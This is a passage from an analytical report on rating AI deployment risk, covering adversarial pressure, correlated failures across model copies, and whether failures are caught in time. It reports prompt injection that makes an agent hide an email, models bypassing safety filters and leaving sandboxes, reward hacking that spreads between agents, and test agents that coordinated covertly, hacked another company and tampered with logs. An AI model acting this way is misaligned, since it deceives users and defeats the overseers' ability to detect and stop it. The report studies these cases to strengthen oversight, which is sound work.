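Obstruction reduces the time margin. The vaccines spoil after 60 minutes, and with a working alarm the staff had 25 minutes to spare. If the opponent silences the alarm and the guard discovers the fault on a round 50 minutes later, the margin becomes 60 − (50 + 15 + 10) = −15 minutes, and the vaccines spoil.

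Attackers can also use an agent to keep its user from noticing a problem. In one scenario from Dziemian and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. After a successful attack, the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. The user sees a normal answer and misses the deadline.

An assessor can avoid counting these effects twice by rating severity, speed and the other criteria as if the failure had happened by chance. The rating for adversarial pressure then covers only what an opponent could add.

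| Rating | What opponents do once control has failed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Nothing, because nobody gains from the failure | Agent that transcribes public archives |
| Moderate | Take what they can from many victims and move on | Shopping assistant |
| High | Choose the moment and hide the failure to gain more from it | Agent that makes a bank's payments |
| Very high | Seek the harm itself and keep obstructing recovery | Agent that directs a ship's missiles in wartime |

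### Armed forces, banks, power grids and consumer services

Armed forces face the strongest pressure from adversaries because an enemy wants to do as much harm as possible and has a budget, staff and weapons for it. It can attack the AI system, its supervisors and the building they work in at the same time. Admiral Bradley told the symposium to expect AI agents to attack US government data, and said the government is working to protect it.

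Banks are attacked every day, mostly by people who want money. Thieves usually need the payment system to keep running, which limits the harm they do, but they also have a strong reason to stay hidden, so a failure may last longer. A hostile state that wanted to cause a panic would have no reason to keep the bank running, and an assessor who considers such an attack credible should rate the bank's stakes very high.

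Power grids usually have few opponents, but the serious ones are capable and may prepare for years. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. They also wiped computers and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the blackout. A grid that a hostile state might attack in this way belongs in the top class, along with the armed forces.

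Consumer services have the most attackers, but each attacker spends little effort on any one user. OpenAI says that an attacker who would once have tried to fool a person can now try to fool its browser agent. Anthropic points out that one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that falls for it when summarising them. In Anthropic's browser tests, safeguards cut the success rate of attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%, but the company wrote that even 1% "represents meaningful risk". A thief who empties one account rarely prevents the user from calling the bank afterwards, so moderate is a fair rating for most of these services.

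### Does conflict lead states to accept less control?

Pressure may also change what kind of system people deploy. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, an August 2026 paper on civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of war between great powers, propose that conflict increases the expected harm from loss of control in three ways:

- Deployment: leaders short of time and resources field AI systems before anyone has made them safe, if safety costs speed or performance.
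- Access: a state whose officials are dead, displaced or overworked gives AI systems their jobs, along with more information and more freedom to act without approval.
- Correction: outsiders can't see what is happening in a war zone, can't tell whether an AI system caused a failure, and may have no safe way to reach the system and shut it down.

Kempkey and colleagues also give reasons why this might be wrong. Leaders at war may avoid unpredictable weapons, since a failure could lose them a battle or their office. Making AI safer may reduce its performance only a little. AI could strengthen a weak administration, and satellite images and AI monitoring could make war zones easier to observe. Kempkey and colleagues are also unsure whether conflict adds much to the pressure that competition over AI already creates.

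They found "little direct historical or empirical evidence" of how conflict affects the likelihood of losing control, and did not try to quantify the effect. They call this the most speculative of their three hypotheses (the others concern great-power war and terrorism). The hypothesis also depends on smaller states and armed groups acquiring very capable systems.

The best evidence for the part about deployment comes from a great power, which is outside the paper's main subject. On 9 January 2026 the US Department of War (2026), the renamed Defense Department, issued an AI strategy in which Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth listed testing and certification rules among the possible "blockers" to remove, and told staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war". Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes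 Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, reports a speech in which Hegseth said that a team could now waive requirements not set by law.

The strategy shows that a government can openly choose speed over control, but not that this choice put less controllable systems in the field or that any of them failed. Hegseth issued it before the 2026 war with Iran and justified it by a race with rivals. This supports the doubt raised in the paper itself, because a race may produce the same haste without a war. For now, the hypothesis is a good reason to ask who approved a military system and how long they tested it, but it is too weak to justify raising a setting's rating by itself.

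### The objection from preparedness

Organisations that expect attacks test their systems, train their staff and keep fallbacks, while an office that has never faced an adversary may do none of this. On this view, a setting under heavy pressure could be safer than one under little pressure. The Ukrainian blackout supports the argument, because staff drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within hours. The US law that Courtney describes also requires the department to adopt a security policy for AI that covers prompt injection and tampering, and to set up a team to assess models.

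But a military can expect an attack without being ready for one. Courtney found no joint standard for which adversarial tests a military AI system must pass, and each service decides for itself how much evidence it needs. The services also routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise new software, whereas Hegseth's strategy calls for the latest models within 30 days of their public release. They can close that gap by testing faster or by testing less, and pressure from adversaries makes it tempting to test less even though it also makes preparation necessary.

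Preparation for human attackers may not carry over to AI either. Manual switching saved the Ukrainian companies because they still had people who could do it, but a company that relies on a switching agent may no longer have them. An assessor should therefore rate the pressure by the opponents alone, and count a fallback towards the rating for timely correction only if staff have practised it with the alarm or the communications link disabled.

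### When the AI system itself may be the opponent

A misaligned AI system could choose when to act and hinder recovery, as a human opponent would. Current evidence for this is mild. While monitoring its internal use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. An outside partner also caught the model reading files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. An agent may do such things just to finish a task, without aiming to escape control. But in at least some tests, Anthropic found that the closely related Mythos 5.1 was better than other models at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing.

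The attack rates above are weak evidence about such a system. Anthropic notes that outside attackers usually don't know the deployment they are attacking and risk detection with every attempt. An agent that works in a company every day already has access, can learn the company's routines, and can wait for months without doing anything suspicious.

An assessor can rate the setting twice, once for failures by chance and once on the assumption that the system wants the failure to continue. For the second rating:

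1. Include any access that the agent could obtain with its present permissions, such as new accounts it could open.
2. Give no credit to safeguards that the agent can change, or that depend on its own reports.
3. Give no credit to a second AI system as a monitor unless there is evidence that it would not cooperate with the first or share its faults.

The crew's physical lock and earthed line still count as safeguards against the electricity company's switching agent because the agent cannot remove them, but a dispatcher watching a screen that the agent fills in does not. The agent could black out a region on the coldest night of the year while the screen shows every line working, so adversarial pressure in this setting rises from whatever outsiders can add to very high.

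The probability that the system is misaligned belongs to risk and should not lower this second rating. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic now rates its own alignment risk "low" instead of "very low". A company that trusts this assessment may reasonably deploy the model, but the model could do the same damage through the company's switches if the assessment were wrong. Where the two ratings are far apart, the setting depends on the model's good behaviour, and the operators need at least one way to stop the model that the model cannot reach.

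## How widely a system is deployed and whether its copies fail together

Operators who can shut off a misbehaving model in their own company usually cannot shut off copies running elsewhere, so rating a single deployment covers only part of the stakes. The rest depends on how many deployments there are (breadth) and how much they tend to fail together (correlation).

Breadth and correlation can vary independently. If 500 hospitals each use a different program to assign beds, a fault in one program affects one hospital. If the only two hospitals in a town use the same program, breadth is low, but one bad update could disrupt both and leave patients with nowhere else in town to go.

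### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers met this problem with back-up pumps. If a reactor has four pumps and each has a 1% chance of failing when needed, independent failures would disable all four once in 100 million times. But pumps of the same make, serviced by the same crew, can all fail because of one mistake. In the 1970s the engineer Karl Fleming proposed a simple way to allow for this, which splits each component's failure probability p into two parts:

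probability of failing from its own cause = (1 − β) × p

probability of failing from a shared cause = β × p

The beta factor model assumes that every component in a group fails when a shared cause occurs, according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page in a software manual. Suppose each of four pumps fails once in 100 times, and β, the share of failures that come from a shared cause, is 10%. All four pumps then fail together once in 1,000 times, which is 100,000 times as often as if they failed independently. The textbook *Risk Assessment* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety systems, uses the same model.

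Suppose 1,000 companies run the same AI agent, and each deployment has a 0.001 chance of failing in a given year. The expected number of failures per year is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. If a tenth of that probability comes from a shared cause that makes every copy fail at once, the expected number is still 1, because 1,000 × 0.0009 + 1,000 × 0.0001 = 1. But all 1,000 deployments now have a 0.0001 chance of failing together each year, or about once in 10,000 years. If the failures were independent, this would practically never happen.

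Whether this matters depends on how harm grows with the number of deployments that fail in the same year:

| Growth of harm | Expected harm, no shared cause | Expected harm, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the number | 1 | 1 |
| With the number to the power 1.5 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| With the square of the number | 2 | 102 |

In the last row, the shared cause adds 0.0001 × 1,000² = 100 units, and independent failures account for the other 2. Squaring the number of failures is a strong assumption, and the middle row shows how much the result depends on it. Harm grows faster than the number of failures when the deployments serve as each other's fallback or need the same people to repair them. If one electricity company's switching agent fails, its neighbours can lend power and repair crews, but not if their own agents have failed too. When 1,000 online shops issue wrong refunds, the total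 harm is mostly the sum of the harm at each shop.

β belongs to the stakes because it doesn't depend on how rare failures are. Once one of the 1,000 deployments has failed, the chance that the other 999 have failed from the same cause is 0.0001 ÷ 0.001 = 10%, and it would still be 10% if failures were a hundred times rarer.

The beta-factor model is crude because a real fault often disables only part of a group. US nuclear analysts mostly use more detailed models that allow for this. Engineers usually choose β for hardware, and values of 1% to 10% are common for sensors and valves. Copies of an AI model share the same flaws, so β could be much higher for a bad update, though it could be low for a flaw that only shows up on rare inputs.

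### A faulty update on 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its Falcon software, and the file crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had crashed 8.5 million computers. No AI was involved. Airlines, hospitals and banks lost their systems on the same morning, and the insurance firm Parametrix put the direct losses of the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

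CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed less than 1% of all Windows machines, so a count of machines would have been a poor guide to the damage. Its customers were mostly large organisations, and many provided services that people couldn't quickly get elsewhere. Repair was slow because a computer that crashes on starting can't download a corrected file, so technicians had to fix many machines by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

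CrowdStrike began releasing this kind of file in stages only after the outage. If it had first sent the file to 1% of the affected computers and waited an hour, it would probably have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. Staged release works for a crash because everyone notices it. An update that made an AI agent slightly too likely to approve payments could pass through every stage before anyone saw a problem.

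### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Buying models from several companies seems likely to lower β. Since 2025, researchers have measured how much it helps by checking how often different language models give the same wrong answer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other, compared with the 33% and 13% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The agreement among accurate models is a bad sign for high-stakes settings, where operators tend to buy the most accurate models.

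Models can share more errors than random choice would produce because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for this by checking which wrong answers the other models in their group of 38 chose. Pairs of models still shared more errors than expected. The excess was about half as large among the pairs whose writing was least alike, measured by how much better a program compressed two models' texts together than separately. But the association was weak, so a difference in writing isn't enough to show that two models will fail independently.

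The results also depend heavily on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions and found a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of a Claude and a Gemini model, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 62 questions of a different kind and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, against an average of 0.90 within a group of weaker models. Neither figure for Claude and Gemini can therefore be assumed to hold for the two companies' models on other tasks.

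Correlation between pairs doesn't show how often a whole group fails. Suppose three models each get two of four questions wrong, and each pair has exactly one wrong question in common. Every pair is then uncorrelated, because 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Yet this can happen in two ways:

| Question | Wrong in the first case | Wrong in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A | A and B |
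| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In the first case all three models get one question in four wrong, and in the second there is no question that all three get wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proved the general point and measured the gap on 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models got 5.2% of the mathematics questions wrong, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from their pairwise correlations. The exact ratio is uncertain because the 5.2% is only 17 of 330 questions, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong.

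Asking several models and taking the majority answer therefore helps less than it seems to. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together got 84% of questions right, while the best single model got 91%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different models. The usual formula for the number of independent opinions that n correlated ones are worth then gives:

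n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.591) ≈ 1.65

Mixing suppliers has some value. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a test in which a majority vote among three versions of a program, all written by AI agents, cut average failures from about 387 to 131. But the paper calls different vendor labels weak evidence that systems are independent, since companies train on overlapping public text and sometimes build on each other's models.

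All these studies measure wrong answers or faulty code, so they provide only indirect evidence about control failures. Two models that miss the same chemistry question may react differently to an instruction hidden in an email.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

Deployments can also fail together because one failure causes another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that tested this with 20,111 agents, most of which ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Writing code just to pass the faulty test counted as cheating.

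When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's code and whether it had been accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

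In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round. The share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of cheaters reached only 12%.

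Some of the growth may not have come from copying, because in a separate test 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, although nobody had shown them a cheat. The cheating also didn't carry over to the next problem, where all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming tasks, so the results don't show how often such a chain would start or how far it would spread in a real company.

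Models responded very differently to seeing a cheat accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 such cases, while gpt-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% after one accepted cheat. Teams that mix several kinds of model might therefore slow the spread of cheating, but each of Vaid's networks ran on a single model.

In an assessment, shared files, message channels and memories count as connections between agents, even if each agent has its own task and permissions. These connections can also cross company boundaries. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that failures can arise between the agents of different organisations, where no single organisation's controls can reach them. If a supplier's agent and a customer's agent start copying each other's shortcuts, each company can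 stop only its own agent.

### Suppliers behind separate settings

Settings that look unrelated may depend on the same few companies. The US advocacy group ARI (2026) points out that a handful of providers build the models that other sectors rely on, so a weakness in one model can reach everything built on it. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) reports on a study of these risks by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen. Firms may depend on the same supplier and lose service together, or their systems may keep running and make the same bad decisions, which wouldn't set off an outage alarm. The study draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich executives, and doesn't measure how often either happens.

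Companies that use different AI models can still have their systems fail together if they rely on the same cloud service. In October 2025, a fault in Amazon's Virginia cloud region interrupted banks, messaging apps and video doorbells around the world for much of a day.

In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper on AI in US critical infrastructure, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) describe how AI and infrastructure depend on each other. AI is becoming essential to managing power grids, transport and communications, and it needs data centres, electricity, water and telecoms to run. For example, a switching agent might run in a data centre powered by the network it controls. If the agent causes a blackout and the data centre's generators run out of fuel, the power company loses the agent and any other software it keeps there, just when it needs them to restore power.

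Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would leave fewer chances for people to step in. They also compare an AI failure at a bank, which might cause an unneeded fraud alert, with one at a utility, which might cut off power or water. The comparison is fair for one bank and one utility, but it could be misleading for a model that many banks share. If their fraud checks began refusing genuine payments on the same morning, a customer with cards from three banks might not be able to pay with any of them.

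Published figures rarely show whether deployments share a cause of failure. Internet Policy Review's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* reports that 86% of UK financial firms use AI and that around half of NHS trusts in England have tools that help radiologists review chest X-rays. These figures show how widely AI is used, but the financial firms might rely on 50 different models or only three. The article focuses on a shared cause of failure that engineers could easily overlook. If a provider runs out of money, its lenders and investors may decide whether the service continues.

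### The case for sharing one model

A fault that is rare in one deployment can be common across many. If an agent makes a certain mistake once in a million tasks and a company gives it 1,000 tasks a day, the company will see the mistake about once every three years. If 1,000 such companies use the same agent, the mistake will happen at one of them about once a day, and the provider can correct it for all of them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. Users complained, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

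This advantage depends on someone collecting reports from all the companies and recognising the pattern. It doesn't help with a fault that a date or a secret command sets off, because nobody sees it until every copy fails at once. The repair also has to reach the copies, which was the difficulty after the CrowdStrike update. A provider can replace a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that customers have downloaded.

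A single model may also be more reliable, since its developers can put all their testing into it, but this may not make up for shared failures. In the example of 1,000 deployments, where harm grows with the square of the number that fail together, the shared model does about 102 units of expected harm a year. Separate models that failed independently would have to fail nearly ten times as often to do the same harm. If harm grows only in proportion to the number that fail, any gain in reliability means the shared model does less expected harm.

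### What to count

Nuclear analysts start by grouping the parts that could fail from the same cause. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, these are usually parts with a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. The same four headings work for AI:

| Similarity | What to look for among AI deployments |
|---|---|
| Mission | Agents that do the same job and would face the same unusual event on the same day |
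| Manufacturer | The same model, or models that one company built on another's |
| Maintenance | Updates that arrive at the same time, or one contractor who sets up every system |
| Environment | The same cloud region, data feed or shared message channel |

The assessor should then find out how many deployments are in the largest group, how many of them a bad update would reach before anyone could stop it, and who would step in if the whole group failed. The number of users matters much less. Severity scales should apply to one deployment at a time, so that the rating for breadth and correlation covers only what the other deployments add.

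| Rating | What one cause can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Affect a few deployments | Archive scanner that one ministry built for itself |
| Moderate | Affect many deployments, with harm that only adds up | Shopping assistants that run on one model |
| High | Affect many deployments that back each other up | Payment agents at most of a country's banks |
| Very high | Affect several sectors that need each other to recover | Agents from one supplier that run power grids, telephone networks and data centres |

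The assessor often won't know which model or cloud service a product uses, because the software company may not tell its customers or may change it without notice. The assessor will also often lack an estimate of β, the fraction of failures that copies share. Nuclear engineers estimate β from decades of failure records, but AI agents have no comparable record. It is reasonable to assume that β is close to 1 for a bad update that reaches every copy at once, and to test different models on the setting's own tasks before assuming that using several models lowers β.

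If that leaves a wide range for β, the assessor can calculate the harm for several values. In the example with 1,000 deployments, where harm grows with the square of the number that fail, a β of 0.01 gives about 12 units of expected harm, 0.1 gives 102 and 1 gives 1,000. If one setting ranks above another only when β is 0.1 or more, their order depends on a guess about β, and the assessor should say so next to the ranking.

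## Whether a failure is noticed and corrected in time

When ChatGPT began to flatter its users, they complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Knight Capital's software also sent out warnings on the morning of its accident, but nobody read them. The criterion of timely correction breaks down into four questions:

- Does the failure leave a visible trace?
- Is someone looking?
- Does the warning reach a person with authority?
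- Can that person stop the system and carry on without it?

People correct a failure only if all four answers are yes, so the chances multiply. Suppose an agent's failures leave a visible trace 95% of the time, and someone sees the trace in 80% of those cases. Suppose also that 30% of the resulting warnings reach a person with authority, who can stop the system 95% of the time:

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.95 ≈ 22%

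Better monitoring that raised the 80% to 95% would improve the result only to 26%. If the company instead got 80% of the warnings to the right person, the result would be 58%.

The detection score in failure mode and effects analysis covers only whether a failure leaves a trace and whether anyone looks for it. The time margin assumes that an attentive person is on duty.

### Who noticed what in the Hugging Face incident

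In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant most of the agents to work separately. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent left a note for others on a shared server on 12 May, and such notes grew into an improvised message board. People noticed signs of trouble several times before OpenAI understood what was happening:

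| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and agents using the internet without permission | The people who led the response in July did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
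| 5 July | Another alert came after the shared server broke down | OpenAI took the server offline, closed some security gaps and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 13 July or soon after | Hugging Face's monitoring flagged an intrusion | Hugging Face shut the intruder out and published a notice on 16 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI had learned of the notice | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
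| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored | The two companies compared evidence, and OpenAI announced its part on 21 July |

The alert of 27 June appears in OpenAI's technical report but not in the timeline of its blog post.

The failure left plenty of traces. The agents wrote about 70,000 messages, and Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. Some agents tried to tamper with the logs of their own work, but investigators could still reconstruct most of what happened.

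People and software were also monitoring at least some of the time, since OpenAI's tools raised alerts in June and July. But OpenAI had not switched on the automatic reviewer it uses in its products. When OpenAI later ran it on records of the incident, it flagged many of the dangerous actions.

The warnings failed mainly because staff noticed the problem but did not correct it. The responders in June knew about the message board, but the on-call staff let the test go on. The leaders of the 5 July response had the authority to take a server offline, and the company did so, but they did not know that the agents were working together. They treated the episode as a security breach of one server. The repair wiped the message board by accident, and the agents rebuilt it on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed. Staff had noticed the problem eight weeks before the company understood it.

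Executives may also receive a warning and not act on it. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report from September. Two employees had warned senior executives by email months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time, and the employees said no new security measures followed. The employees are anonymous, but the newspaper saw the messages. Warning a person with authority therefore helps only if that person is also free to accept a delay.

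Stopping the system was comparatively easy because no customer depended on the tests. Even so, OpenAI reported that it had shut down the whole family of research models by 23 July, but then found another version still running, which it stopped on 29 July. Operators need a complete list of where a system runs in order to stop it.

### Where the accounts differ

Accounts differ on the number of agents. METR, which evaluates AI models, and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research identified about 1,200 agents that used the message board, 700 of which joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, gives the same total for 7 to 13 July, but Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026)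 puts the number in the thousands. The lower figure is more reliable because it comes from the people who examined the records, but it leaves out any agents that used the message board only in May or June.

Hugging Face's reconstruction dates the attack to 9–13 July, according to Fortune (2026), while OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's live systems to 11–13 July. The companies are probably counting from different steps of the attack.

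The first statement and the technical report also leave different impressions of who noticed the break-in first. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the break-in and said its security team had discovered the activity internally. The technical report shows that the alert on 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network, and that nothing connected it to Hugging Face until the next day. Hugging Face had found the intrusion days before.

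Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an intruder spread through its systems over a weekend and was detected the following week. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend slowed it down. It still noticed within about four days of the reported start of the attack. OpenAI took ten days to see the alert that led it to the cause. The people harmed by a failure may notice it before the operator does, so an assessor should ask whether outsiders would notice a failure and whom they could call.

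After noticing the attack, Hugging Face tried to analyse it with AI models from commercial providers, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Responders who count on an AI system should check beforehand that it will process the material they would need to analyse in an emergency.

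### Would anyone have stopped the tests?

OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signs could have led to an earlier response. Those signs were harder to recognise at the time. The note of 12 May was only a question about whether another agent had a missing file. Researchers who train models see odd behaviour all the time, and a lab that stopped every test for every oddity would get little done.

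This defence is weaker for 27 June. By then responders had a security alert, a group of agents communicating without permission, and a test whose whole purpose was hacking. Pausing a test for a day does little harm compared with an intrusion into another company. OpenAI might still have restarted the test after a pause, as it did in July, so an earlier stop would have helped only if the staff had worked out what the agents were doing.

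In another case, at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a mistake in the set-up made a test of hacking skills impossible to solve. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to get into the institute's own systems. The security alert worked as intended, and the attempt did no damage and leaked nothing. One such success is weak evidence that an organisation is vigilant, because the failures it misses never enter its records.

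According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), an assessment published in May found that agents inside leading AI companies could not hide a large unauthorised deployment from an active company investigation. Consistent with this, OpenAI identified its own agents within a day of investigating the alert of 19 July. But for eight weeks there was no such investigation, so the assessment is a poor guide to how soon a company will begin one.

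Monitoring may also become less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, UK AISI, December 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening. A good rating on this criterion can therefore go out of date when the operator installs a new model, even if the staff and procedures stay the same.

### RAND's emergency proposals

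A year before the incident, the research organisation RAND published proposals for emergencies of this kind. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They sort their recommendations under three headings:

- Detection: governments and developers should agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for recognising it, improve the tests that look for warning signs, and share information, including on who has large amounts of computing power.
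- Escalation: developers should write down who must hear of a problem and when, and practise this regularly. Governments should consider compulsory reporting of risks and incidents, and should set up disclosure channels and protection for whistleblowers.
- Containment: developers should prepare rapid and flexible ways to contain a system, and research better ones, because ordinary security tools may not be enough once an AI system controls significant resources.

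The escalation proposals most closely match what went wrong at OpenAI. If a written rule had required staff to tell a named executive when agents communicated without permission, the decision of 27 June would not have been left to the on-call staff. Protected channels might have given the two employees somewhere else to go after executives turned them down.

Somani and colleagues, however, define loss of control by its potentially catastrophic consequences, and nothing that staff saw in May or June looked catastrophic. A threshold based on the size of the harm would probably not have been crossed until 11 July. Thresholds work better if they name things staff can observe early, such as an agent using a password that nobody gave it. The recommendations also mainly address governments and AI developers, so an electricity company or a hospital that runs someone else's model has to write its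 own version.

### Five warning levels

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. The institute, a US think tank, lists seven indicators of a possible loss of control. They are scheming, manipulation of people, deception, resistance to shutdown or correction, acquiring resources without permission, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and a gradual drift in a model's behaviour. The warning level depends on where and how often these appear:

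| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation with no indicators |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern across deployments |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in one case, signs of strategic concealment, and measurable harm |
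| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective, and large-scale harm with few ways to contain it |

On 27 June the behaviour of OpenAI's agents was at level 1 because it was confined to tests. Two weeks later they were inside another company's live systems. That incident showed several indicators, concealment and measurable harm, but it was not widespread, and the definition of level 4 does not make clear whether one of its conditions is enough or all are required. If one is enough, the incident went straight from level 1 to level 4. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually in most cases. There were signs for two months in this case, but the level would have changed only at the end.

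The levels suit their main purpose of helping policymakers follow AI as a whole. They are less useful for a single deployment setting because they ignore what the system can do there. An archive scanner and a targeting system that showed the same indicator would get the same level. An operator can adapt the levels by deciding in advance how to respond to each one. The company with the switching agent might read the agent's logs daily at level 1, require a dispatcher's approval for every switch at level 2, and go back to manual switching at level 3, without waiting for harm.

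### Combat, power grids, classified analysis and AI research

The four questions have very different answers in different settings:

| Setting | Visible trace | Someone looking | Warning reaches authority | Stopping and carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat | Explosions are obvious, but who was hit may not be | Many people, few of them near the target | The chain of command is clear but slow under fire | Sometimes there is no safe state |
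| Power grid | A blackout is obvious at once, but a dangerous setting is not | Control room staff, day and night | Usually a short chain | Possible if dispatchers can still switch by hand |
| Classified analysis cell | A wrong report looks like a right one | Only people with clearance | Leaders see the conclusion and seldom the evidence | Easy to stop, but the error may already have spread |
| AI research | Logs record nearly everything | Nobody can read all the logs | On-call staff may take strange behaviour for normal | Easy to stop, at the cost of a delay |

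In combat, people close to the harm often know something is wrong before the people who could stop it do. In October 2015 a US gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. US investigators found that the organisation reached an American officer by telephone 12 minutes after the firing began. Commanders took another 17 minutes to realise the mistake, and by then the aircraft had stopped firing. No AI was involved, but stopping an autonomous weapon would depend on the same kind of telephone call. A malfunction may also pass for an ordinary mistake amid the wreckage and confusion of enemy action.

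Power grids have the most visible failures, because customers notice a blackout within seconds and every control room measures the network's frequency continuously. The stage before a blackout is harder to see. On 14 August 2003 the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, failed without any warning in the control room. As at OpenAI, one group knew about the fault and a different group needed to know. The company's computer staff restarted the servers but did not tell the dispatchers about the lost alarms, and the dispatchers took about an hour and a half to realise the alarms had failed. Half an hour later a blackout spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario and cut off about 50 million people.

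Failures are least visible in a classified analysis cell. If the false report about the Chinese ship had only raised suspicion of the ship's owner instead of prompting a boarding, it could have stayed in the files for years. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US intelligence agencies relied heavily on one informant, code-named Curveball, for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. Some officers doubted the informant, but a presidential commission found that their doubts did not reach Secretary of State Colin Powell before he presented the claim to the United Nations. The CIA withdrew the informant's reports in 2004, more than a year after the invasion.

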